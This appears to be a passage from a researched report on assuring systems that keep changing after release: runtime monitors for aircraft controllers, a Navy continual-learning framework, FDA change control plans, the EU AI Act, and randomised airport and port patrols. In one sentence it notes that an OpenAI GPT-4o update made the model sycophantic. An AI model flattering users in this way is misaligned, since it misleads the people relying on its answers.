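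The agenda also identifies weaknesses in the monitor. Some safety conditions depend on facts that the system can't observe in flight, and others take too long to compute. Engineers may set a switching threshold from tests, for example by finding how uncertain a vision system usually is before it fails. Such a threshold provides useful evidence but no formal guarantee. If the vision system misses an obstacle completely, the monitor may classify the situation as safe because its calculation, though correct, relies on inaccurate data.

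A monitor on the X-15 could in principle have switched from the MH-96, its adaptive control system, to simpler controls when the tail surfaces began swinging at full speed. It would have had at most 17 seconds to act, with the aircraft upside down in a dive at more than four times the speed of sound. Engineers could have guaranteed that the switch would work only if they had also verified the simpler controls in those conditions.

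### The US Navy's framework for continual learning

A system that stays within its limits may still become worse at its job. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) tried to address this at the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, part of the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR). Their paper, *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, presents a framework for monitoring and correcting the decline, intended for vision software that tracks activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships.

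The framework uses several image classifiers, each trained on different data. A manager program combines their answers, giving more weight to classifiers with higher trust scores. These scores reflect, among other things, how close an image is to the classifier's training data and how strongly the classifier's output favors one answer. Nobody labels the live images, so the system cannot measure its own accuracy and needs these indirect measures instead. If trust falls too low, a monitor can alert the users, start retraining or shut the system down.

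Each classifier also has two sets of weights, a reserve set and an active set that changes with new data. The active set may replace the reserve only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the reserve has either failed them or, in a system set to maximise performance, is performing worse than the active set. The operator can require a person to approve the replacement. This puts a release check inside the deployed system, much like the one Cursor runs before each new version of Composer.

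Goodman and colleagues tested the framework on small greyscale images of rotated digits. One classifier, trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees, identified every digit turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 percent of those turned by 90 to 120 degrees. For monitoring, a separate network trained to reproduce familiar images detected the change in the data fairly well, because its errors grew as the rotation moved further from what it had seen.

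Retraining made no significant difference in one set of trials, where the rotation changed by 10 degrees at each step. It helped considerably in another, where the digits came from ranges that moved by 5 to 20 degrees at a time, but only if the system also replaced its old training data quickly. With slow replacement or no retraining, confidence fell and the monitor raised an alert. Goodman and colleagues describe the first data as changing quickly and the second as changing slowly, but the step sizes overlap, so speed alone may not explain the difference. They ran each set of trials only three times.

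Tests on rotated digits are also very different from operations on a crowded flight deck in bad weather. The framework includes components to predict future performance and certify it for a certain period, but Goodman and colleagues left experiments on both for future work. The results support using a monitor to decide when a classifier needs attention, but they don't yet show that anyone can certify how the classifier will perform after retraining.

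### Approving a system that keeps learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. It treats the two as different problems of safety assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models trained offline and frozen when approved, so the guidance does not cover online learning. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, a step towards formal rules.

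The distinction has a statistical reason. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose collecting evidence about a component while it runs in shadow mode, where its outputs do not affect the vehicle. They divide operating conditions into situations, such as a rainy night with little wind, and assume that the chance of failure stays roughly constant within each.

If a locked component has no failures in 3,000 independent trials in one situation, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate there is below 1 in 1,000. If the component instead changes after every 100 trials, and none of them fail, the engineer can use only the last 100 to test the latest version directly. With the same confidence, those trials alone support a limit of only about 3 percent. Trials of earlier versions may still be relevant, but the engineer needs a reason to think that the updates have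 not changed the failure rate. Long experience in service is one of the best kinds of evidence for a fixed component, but it is much weaker evidence for one that keeps learning.

The October 2026 agenda proposes linking every safety claim to the assumptions behind it, so that some of the older evidence can still be used after an update. An update that preserves a component's agreed inputs, outputs and stated properties might need only local checks, while one that changes how the system represents obstacles could invalidate claims about several other components. But the agenda is a research programme, and it lists the rules for deciding which evidence remains valid as an unsolved problem. A regulator could also approve planned changes in advance, as some do for medical devices, but that is difficult when nobody knows what the system will encounter.

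The best objection to admitting only fixed systems is that a fixed controller may fail after damage, which can within a second make an aircraft unlike the one its designers tested. A fallback controller has the same weakness. In the descent example, if damage halves the fallback's ability to slow the descent, stopping from 50 metres per second takes 275 metres instead of 150. A monitor that switches at 1,150 metres would then let the aircraft sink to 875 metres.

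The X-15 gives some support to this objection. The MH-96 coped with a distorted tail surface and with an experimental coating that made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other. In a simulator, it gave acceptable handling even when engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not fly the aircraft unaided. But the simulator test compared the MH-96 with no automatic stabilisation, so it doesn't show how a good fixed controller would have done. NASA fitted conventional fixed-gain controllers to the other two X-15s, and pilots rated these about as highly as the MH-96 except where the air was thin.

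The F-15 tests dealt more directly with damage, and the network made handling worse in one of the cases it was meant to improve. The objection is right that a fixed controller can be inadequate, but a learning one wouldn't necessarily do better. One compromise would be to allow adaptation only after a confirmed failure. The system would then behave as tested on almost every flight, but adaptation would first be used for real while the pilot was also trying to work out how the damaged aircraft responded.

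## Medical devices whose updates are approved in advance

Makers of medical software can collect new cases for months, retrain a model and test it before any patient depends on it, but they need permission to release it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, so it generally requires a new submission for later changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that a device could move away from the version the FDA reviewed if it keeps learning. But if every retraining required a new submission, some manufacturers would probably leave an outdated model in use.

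A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA for a device. The plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress made it law in December 2022.

### What the law allows

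Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a manufacturer can change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The section does not mention AI. The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't sell a poor device by promising that it will improve as it learns.

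Most AI devices reach the US market by a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, the predicate. Of the 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026 counted in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, 96.2 percent came by this route. Section 515C requires manufacturers to compare a new device with the version of the predicate that the FDA reviewed, not with a version later changed under a plan. Otherwise a series of devices, each similar to the one before, could end up very different from anything the FDA had reviewed.

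### The three parts of a plan

The statute leaves most of a plan's contents to the FDA. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts in detail, and the current 2025 edition keeps all three. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the current edition also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from them still has to meet the legal standard.

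The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects. The FDA wants a few specific, testable changes. A manufacturer might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the new version. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it, but may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will prevent tampering with the training data and whether it has a plan for rolling back an update.

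The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed why the combined effect matters, since changes that looked harmless separately made the model sycophantic together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original version detects 90 percent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to 5 percentage points. The manufacturer tests a new version on 400 patients who did become unstable, and it detects 352 of them, or 88 percent. Chance affects this result, so the manufacturer calculates a lower limit:

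0.88 − 1.645 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400) ≈ 0.853

With 95 percent confidence, the new version detects at least 85.3 percent of emergencies. That is above the required 85 percent, so the manufacturer can release it if it also produces significantly fewer false alarms.

The next version detects 344 of the 400, or 86 percent, with a lower limit of 83.1 percent. That limit is within 5 points of the previous version's 88 percent, so the new version would pass that comparison, but it fails against the original. The FDA recommends both comparisons, so small losses can't add up unnoticed over many releases.

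### Which changes need a new submission

For most devices, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission if it is not in the plan or does not follow the protocol. Most changes to the plan itself also need one. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA may seize the devices or seek an injunction.

The FDA's examples show how narrow a plan can be. The maker of a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions may extend it to two more smartphones if their cameras meet the specification in the plan. The maker would need a new submission to switch to a thermal camera or to offer the program directly to patients.

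In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan includes this retraining, but the manufacturer has to establish the correct answers using a different method from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission.

The limits on pre-approved updates also apply to improvements. In one version of the intensive care example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. Nobody had planned for this ability, and the protocol contains no method for testing it, so the manufacturer can't advertise it until the FDA has reviewed it. Similarly, the maker of an ultrasound assistant can't claim better performance in a group of children without a new submission, even though the device's approved use already includes them.

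### Learning without a human decision

The FDA's guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls continuous learning. A plan should state whether updates are automatic, manual or both, and how often they will occur. This can range from once a year or less, which leaves a device mostly locked, to continuously during use. The FDA promises only to consider plans for automatic updates. It recognises that these updates add complexity, suggests that manufacturers limit what they may change, and advises manufacturers to discuss the proposal with the agency before applying.

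The acceptance test still applies when no person decides whether to install an update. A device could retrain overnight, test the new version on stored cases and install it by morning if it passed. A device that changed after every patient would have to finish the test before the next patient arrived, or rely on limits proved in advance, like those on the alarm threshold.

Updates may also differ between hospitals. The ventilator plan, for example, allows the manufacturer to adapt the software to particular sites. Two hospitals may then have different versions of the same authorised device, as with the retailer's two customer-service agents. The FDA recommends that the labelling include information about these local changes.

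Most AI devices still have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. There seems to be no comparable public count for 2025 or 2026, and no public count of plans that allow a device to update itself without a person approving the release. Many of the 28 devices may be locked models that their manufacturers retrain from time to time.

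### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve is a locked device of this kind. It helps doctors non-invasively diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the device and its plan through the De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that the manufacturer made under the plan.

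The plan lists the types of change the manufacturer may make and contains a protocol for developing, testing and controlling each one. In this case the manufacturer retrained the diagnostic model. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. Before release, the manufacturer also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one in any subgroup examined.

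Together these tests set a firm minimum for average performance, because the overall targets stay the same across updates. The minimum for subgroups is less firm, because small losses could add up if the manufacturer compares each version only with the previous one.

The FDA recommends that the labelling of a device like Fibresolve state that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should not describe changes the manufacturer has not yet released, because users might think they already had them. A public summary should outline the planned changes and the tests, although the manufacturer may leave out trade secrets.

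Doctors also need to know which version produced a result. Suppose a patient has a lung scan before an update and another after it, and Fibresolve gives different answers. The difference may come from a change in the patient's lungs or only from the update. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will run earlier patient data through the updated model and tell users if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way.

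### Why 300 cases are needed, and when

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a new version fails in less than 1 percent of cases. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases would be

0.99ⁿ

If a device fails in 1 percent of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent cases is just under 5 percent. A manufacturer that sees no failures in 299 cases can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. If it sees one failure, it needs 473 cases in total to reach the same conclusion.

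A manufacturer that released a version every week and had to show this again for each version would need 52 × 300 = 15,600 cases a year. If it released a version every five hours, as with Cursor's Composer, it would need more than half a million.

Testing for missed diseases requires even more patients, because only those who have the disease count. If 5 percent of patients have it, the manufacturer has to examine about 6,000 to find 300 usable cases. Weekly releases would require 312,000 patients a year, and someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each of them.

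Even this much testing would lead to some wrong decisions. A version that fails in only 0.1 percent of cases has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 cases, so a rule that allows no failures would reject about a quarter of such versions. If all 52 versions in a year failed in exactly 1 percent of cases, two or three of them would probably pass by luck.

### When earlier evidence can be reused

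A manufacturer can avoid much of this work by storing 300 cases with confirmed diagnoses and running every new version on them. The cases stay useful only if the developers don't learn too much about them. If a version fails on three stored scans, and the developers study those scans and retrain the model until it gets them right, the next perfect score would be weak evidence about how the model performs on other patients. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they use test data more than once. A manufacturer could, for instance, tell the developers only whether a version passed, and regularly replace some of the cases. New cases also help keep the test representative of current patients, equipment and medical practice.

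Comparing the outputs of the old and new versions can reduce the work further. If the old version fails in at most 1 percent of cases, and the new one gives a different answer in at most 0.1 percent, then the new one fails in at most 1.1 percent. It can fail only where the old version also failed or where the two disagree. Nobody needs to know the correct diagnosis for this comparison, so the manufacturer can use ordinary scans. About 3,000 scans without a disagreement would support the figure of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. (Both limits could be wrong, so confidence in the combined figure is only about 90 percent.)

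This reasoning suits updates that should not change the software's answers. In one FDA example, a manufacturer's update makes software that highlights possible cancers run 20 percent faster. An update meant to correct many wrong answers will produce many disagreements between the versions, and doctors will have to establish which version was right. They can concentrate on the cases where the versions differ, unless both versions made the same mistake in many of the other cases.

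The FDA allows a protocol to use only some of the device's original tests if the manufacturer justifies the difference. If the manufacturer later applies for a change outside the plan, it summarises the updates it has already made, and the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. Once the FDA has cleared the updated device through such a submission, other manufacturers may use that version as a predicate.

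### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices as well as systems for recruitment and credit scoring. Before release, a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

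Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance do not count as substantial. The provider must describe these changes in the technical documentation at the first assessment, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

The Act therefore deals expressly with learning after release, which the US statute does not. It covers how a provider should test changes in much less detail than the FDA's guidance does. Presumably a provider could not simply write that its model "will keep learning from new data", because that would not specify any particular change. How much detail is enough will depend on standards and on the bodies that carry out the assessments.

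Article 15(4) adds a duty with no close equivalent in section 515C. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose software selects which lung scans lead to a biopsy, and then learns from the biopsy results. Those results will include healthy patients it flagged by mistake, but none of the sick patients it missed. The software may become increasingly confident that a certain kind of scan needs no biopsy, because no result ever contradicts that prediction. A provider could reduce this risk by following up a random sample of the patients the software did not flag, which is a form of exploration.

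The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Nobody yet knows from experience how strictly assessors will read Article 43(4).

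### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan makes foreseen changes fairly predictable. A hospital that has read a good public summary can know what next year's model will be for, which inputs it will accept and what minimum performance it must reach, though not the model's parameters. In this respect a plan resembles runtime assurance in aircraft, except that under a plan the manufacturer checks each version before release, while in runtime assurance a monitor checks each action in flight.

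The manufacturer also has to foresee what could go wrong with a planned change. Suppose 5 percent of the intensive care patients have an unusual heart rhythm, and a retrained version detects 60 percent of their emergencies instead of 90 percent. If nothing changes for the other patients, overall detection falls only from 90 to 88.5 percent, and the version will probably pass the test on 400 patients. The FDA asks manufacturers to evaluate high-risk subgroups separately, but someone has to recognize that this subgroup needs testing. The test would also include only about 20 patients with the rhythm, too few to measure the loss precisely.

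Outsiders often lack the information to spot such a gap. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 43.5 percent of the public summaries for 2024 reported the sex of the patients in the data, and 15.5 percent reported their race or ethnicity.

One objection is that plans are too strict, because they delay useful changes that nobody foresaw. If a new infection alters the appearance of lung scans, a manufacturer may know how to retrain its model but have no authorised plan that covers the change. Patients would meanwhile depend on the old version. This delay is a real drawback, especially where conditions change quickly. But the manufacturer can still make a new submission and warn doctors about the problem while the FDA reviews the update. If a device learned about the infection by itself, the hospital would have no assurance that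 it had learned the right thing.

Generative AI will make it harder to write a complete plan. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about such devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), they could change through their underlying model, prompts, retrieval methods or guardrails. The underlying model may belong to another company, so a device maker might have to plan for changes it does not control. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may need to monitor that model as well as their own, and that the discussion paper is not yet policy.

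The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about these devices before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can reveal failures that no plan covered, but it takes time. Suppose a device's failure rate rises from 1 to 2 percent after an update. In 1,000 cases, a hospital would expect about 20 failures instead of 10, enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. But the hospital would first need to know the correct diagnosis in all 1,000 cases, and by then about ten more patients would have received a wrong result than at the old rate.

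## Randomised security patrols at airports and ports

Airport police need their own officers to know where tomorrow's checkpoint will be without letting an attacker find out, whereas a hospital wants everyone who uses its software to know what the next version will do. The police rarely have enough people to cover every road and terminal all day, so a patrol that keeps to a timetable leaves gaps that anyone can find by watching. Choosing patrols at random removes the fixed timetable, but it only helps if the police set the right probabilities.

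### The best patrol for two terminals

Suppose one patrol has to protect two terminals, A and B. An attack on an unguarded terminal does 4 units of damage at A and 1 at B, and an attack on a guarded terminal does none. The attacker strikes once and wants to do as much damage as possible.

If the patrol always guards A, the attacker goes to B and the loss is 1. If it guards B every fifth day and A on the other days, the attacker waits for the fifth day and attacks A, and the loss is 4.

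Now let the patrol make a new draw every day and guard A with probability p. An attack on A then costs 4(1 − p) on average, and an attack on B costs p. An attacker who knows p picks the more damaging target, so the expected loss is

max[4(1 − p), p]

A fair coin gives an expected loss of 2, because the attacker goes to A and finds it unguarded half the time. That is twice the loss from always guarding A. Raising p makes A a worse target and B a better one, and the larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal:

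4(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.8

The expected loss is then 0.8. Random patrols do better than always guarding A only if p is strictly between 0.75 and 1. The coin makes patrols hardest to guess, with 1 bit of entropy against 0.72 for the best draw, but it protects less well.

The police can publish the figure of 0.8 without weakening the patrol, because at that figure an attacker can expect to do the same damage at either target. The timetable guarded A on the same share of days, but it failed because the attacker could tell which days those were. The expected damage is only an average, and an attack on A still succeeds one time in five, causing the full damage of 4.

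Randomising patrols helps only against an opponent who reacts. *Randomized Strategies* (LaValle, 2020) shows that without one, randomising cannot beat the best fixed action, because the expected loss from a random choice is a weighted average of the losses from the fixed ones. If the danger were a fire, equally likely at either terminal, always guarding A would lose 0.5 on average, always guarding B would lose 2, and any random mix of the two would lose an amount in between.

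People are also bad at making random choices unaided, according to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, which notes that an opponent in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors can exploit any pattern or bias. A police officer who tries to write an irregular rota by hand has the same difficulty, which is one reason to let software randomise it.

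### Leader and follower

The usual model for such software is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and picks the best reply. Here the police lead and the attacker follows. In the two-terminal example it makes no difference who moves first, because every loss to the police is an equal gain to the attacker (a zero-sum game). In other games, committing first can be an advantage. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008), in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, illustrate this with a small game, in which the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's:

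| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays top, which is better whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays left, and the leader gets 2. A leader who can commit to bottom gets 3, because the follower then prefers right. A leader who commits to choosing between top and bottom by tossing a fair coin gets 3.5 on average, because the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, and so plays right.

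The leader can do slightly better by playing top two-thirds of the time. The follower is then indifferent, and if it still plays right, the leader gets about 3.67. Software for security games usually assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour.

A commitment only works if the follower can see it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) discusses the worry that real attackers may not observe the defender's strategy, so a game with simultaneous moves may be a better model. In the table, the leader gains nothing by planning to play bottom if the follower can't see the leader's strategy. This matters less in a zero-sum game like the police example, where guarding A with probability 0.8 gives the police the best guarantee whether or not the attacker has been watching.

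### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Researchers at the University of Southern California built ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. In August 2007, the police began using it for checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November for dog patrols in the terminals. They had previously followed a fixed, repeating sequence of checkpoints, so the date determined the location, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010).

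For each time slot, officers enter the number of checkpoints they can staff. The program also uses traffic or passenger volumes by time of day, since heavy traffic makes an attacker harder to catch. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that the payoffs came from long consultations with the airport's safety experts, who ultimately linked them to the number of lives at stake. Police and attacker have separate payoffs because an attacker may value the publicity from even a failed attack.

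The police do not know what kind of attacker they face, so the program works with several types, such as a well-financed group with a probability of 20 percent and an amateur with 80. Simplified, it chooses the probabilities x that maximise

Σ p(l) · Σ x(i) · R(l, i, j(l))

Here p(l) is the probability of attacker type l, and x(i) is the probability that the police choose the set of checkpoints i. R is the police's payoff when type l attacks road j(l), the best road for that type given x. The attacker may also choose not to attack. For the dog patrols, the largest game for one type of attacker had 784 possible actions for the police and eight for the attacker. With four types, the program solved the game within 80 seconds.

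The answer is a mixed strategy, and the program draws the schedule from it. In an example from Pita and colleagues, the police have two checkpoints to place on three roads, and the third road, C, matters much less than A and B. A likely solution is to cover A and B 70 percent of the time, A and C 15 percent, and B and C 15 percent. Roads A and B then each have a checkpoint 85 percent of the time, and C has one 30 percent of the time. The program draws one of the three pairs for each slot and shows it to the officers in a spreadsheet.

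Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint at a certain time, or require at least one within a set of slots. This lets them act on intelligence that isn't in the program, but it also changes the probabilities. If they forbid C in the example, the program always chooses A and B, and an attacker who notices can use C safely. ARMOR therefore warns officers when they force a very unlikely combination or forbid a very likely one, but they make the final decision. Pita and colleagues considered overrides essential, but Taylor and colleagues found that the officers had not changed the recommended schedules.

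The dog handlers disliked their first schedules, which prescribed each patrol in detail. They preferred a looser one that let them respond to events. Any such freedom puts some human choice back into the patrol, along with whatever habits the handlers have.

### Testing ARMOR

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with uniformly random ones, scoring both with the game's own payoffs. Three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR did better than six scheduled uniformly. On one Friday, for example, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. Like the fair coin at the two terminals, the uniform schedule guards unimportant places as often as important ones. But the comparison assumes that the payoffs and the model of the attacker are correct, so it shows that ARMOR solved its game well but provides little evidence about real attackers.

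The payoffs could easily be wrong. If the loss from an attack on terminal A is 9 instead of 4, the patrol should guard A with probability 0.9, and keeping to 0.8 raises its expected loss from 0.9 to 1.8. In one test of ARMOR, the researchers multiplied all the police's losses from successful attacks by four, and the recommended strategies hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the schedule can tolerate wrong payoffs, because the test preserved the relative importance of the targets. Multiplying both losses by four in the two-terminal example would also leave the answer at 0.8. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the schedule. They found that the way attackers break ties made little difference.

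Laboratory experiments tested the assumption that attackers behave rationally. Paid volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates who guarded it according to different schedules. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniformly random ones in every condition, whether the players could observe the pirates' strategy perfectly or not at all. The volunteers may have planned less carefully than terrorists would.

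The airport's records show that the checkpoints moved around. From one week to the next, the share of placements at checkpoint 2 during the same shift rose from just under 5 percent to about 24 percent, and the share at checkpoint 4 rose from 0 to 14 percent. These percentages are consistent with 21 placements a week, and with so few random draws, swings of this size can be expected. An auditor would therefore need many weeks of records to check whether the police were following the intended probabilities.

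In January 2009 officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops and made five arrests. One vehicle contained 16 handguns, four rifles and several other weapons. *AI for Social Impact* reports that the police seized significantly more guns and drugs after they adopted ARMOR, and that they kept using it for another ten years. However, a larger security budget had allowed them to run several checkpoints a day instead of one. With more checkpoints, they would have found more guns under almost any schedule, and Pita and colleagues point out that the arrests did not come from a controlled experiment.

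### PROTECT and the imperfect attacker

The US Coast Guard has used a related program, PROTECT, for its patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes how it works. A boat starts at its base, visits some of the port's nine patrol areas, and returns within a time limit. In each area the crew may do something quick, such as passing by, or something slower that is more likely to stop an attack. The program considers every combination of areas and activities that fits within the limit.

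Risk analysts assigned each target a value based on factors such as possible deaths and economic damage. If a patrol has probability E of stopping an attack on a target, the Coast Guard's expected payoff is

E × reward + (1 − E) × penalty

With a reward of 150, a penalty of −50 and an E of 0.5, the expected payoff is 50. PROTECT treats the game as zero-sum for simplicity.

ARMOR assumes that the attacker always finds the best target. PROTECT instead assumes that attackers make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If an attack on target i is worth G(i) to the attacker, the probability of that attack is

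q(i) = e^(λG(i)) / Σ e^(λG(j))

where the sum runs over all targets j. When λ is 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker approaches perfect rationality. The researchers settled on a λ of 1.5 after considering the range from 0.5 to 4.

This assumption weakens the guarantee. In the two-terminal example, an attacker with a λ of 1.5 sometimes picks the worse target, so the patrol can spend more time at A. Guarding A with probability 0.88 lowers the expected loss against such an attacker from 0.80 to about 0.74. But a perfectly rational attacker would go to B and cause an expected loss of 0.88.

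The change can still be worthwhile if patrols don't go to plan. In simulations, An and colleagues let each target's actual coverage differ from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, as might happen when the Coast Guard calls a crew away. PROTECT did better than the method used in ARMOR at every level of attacker rationality they tested. The two-terminal example shows why. If a planned probability of 0.8 turns out to be 0.7 or 0.9 with equal chance, and the attacker knows which, the average loss is 1.05. With a planned 0.88 and the same errors, it is 0.93, because too little cover at A causes a much larger loss than too little at B.

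To produce a schedule, the program draws a set of areas and activities using the calculated probabilities, then picks the order of visits and the starting time uniformly at random. Randomising the order makes the boat's movements harder to predict and does not change the payoffs in the model.

An and colleagues compared patrols before and after the Coast Guard adopted PROTECT. Earlier patrols peaked on one day of the week and were rare on another, and crews did not visit the more valuable targets consistently. Under PROTECT the weekly pattern disappeared, and the more valuable targets got more visits throughout the week. The Coast Guard blurred the numbers for security reasons and redrew the patrol areas between the two periods, so outsiders can see that the pattern changed but cannot measure by how much.

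The Coast Guard also had mock attackers assess the port before and after, and they concluded that deterrence had improved. Crews began to report illegal activity, which had no documented reports before, although the number of boats had not increased. But the mock attackers had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, and An and colleagues credit the improvement to the guidance and PROTECT together. The Coast Guard considered the trial a success. It introduced the system in New York in early 2012 and later in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

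### Why rare attacks leave so little evidence

Neither evaluation could count the attacks that the patrols prevented. Suppose an airport would suffer one serious attack every ten years on average, and a new schedule halves that rate. The probability of a decade without an attack is 37 percent under the old schedule and 61 percent under the new one, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the new schedule works. An airport would need about 30 years without an attack to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in ten years, and even that wouldn't show whether the patrols were the reason.

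Police could in principle test ARMOR by switching it on and off on different days, but Taylor and colleagues call this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Much of the relevant data is also secret. Seizure counts are hard to interpret, since a fall may mean that smugglers have given up or that they have found a better route. Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing arrests at checkpoints with arrests made by other methods over the same period. If arrests rose only at checkpoints, that would be better evidence that ARMOR works, but researchers could not get the figures.

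Common offences are easier to study than terrorism. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists TRUSTS, a related system that researchers have evaluated on the Los Angeles Metro for deterring fare evasion. Inspectors find fare evaders every day, so comparing patrol schedules can produce useful data within weeks. The results may not apply to terrorists, who prepare for longer and have different aims.

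There is good evidence that ARMOR and PROTECT removed patterns an attacker could have used, but much weaker evidence that this reduced the number of attacks.

### What the operator knows and the attacker does not

LaValle separates defining a random strategy, which sets the probability of each action, from applying it, when a random draw determines the action. The officers at Los Angeles see the result of the draw in advance and can check it, change it or arrange staff around it. The week's checkpoints are therefore fully predictable to them, while an attacker can know at most the probabilities.

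The protection therefore depends on keeping the draw secret. If an attacker at the two terminals learns which one has the patrol today, the other is open, and the expected loss is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

This is double the loss without the leak, and worse than always guarding A. An attacker who sees a whole week's schedule can wait for a day when A is unguarded, and 79 percent of weeks have at least one such day. Publicity about the program is much less dangerous than a leaked schedule. Television and newspapers covered ARMOR widely, and Taylor and colleagues argue that public knowledge of the program does not make it less effective and may deter people.

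A patrol also stops being secret once it is in place, because anyone driving past can see a checkpoint. Before ARMOR, each checkpoint stayed in place all day, so an attacker who found it in the morning could plan an afternoon attack around it. The police now move checkpoints during the day. An and colleagues left the problem of attackers who watch patrols in real time to later versions of PROTECT.

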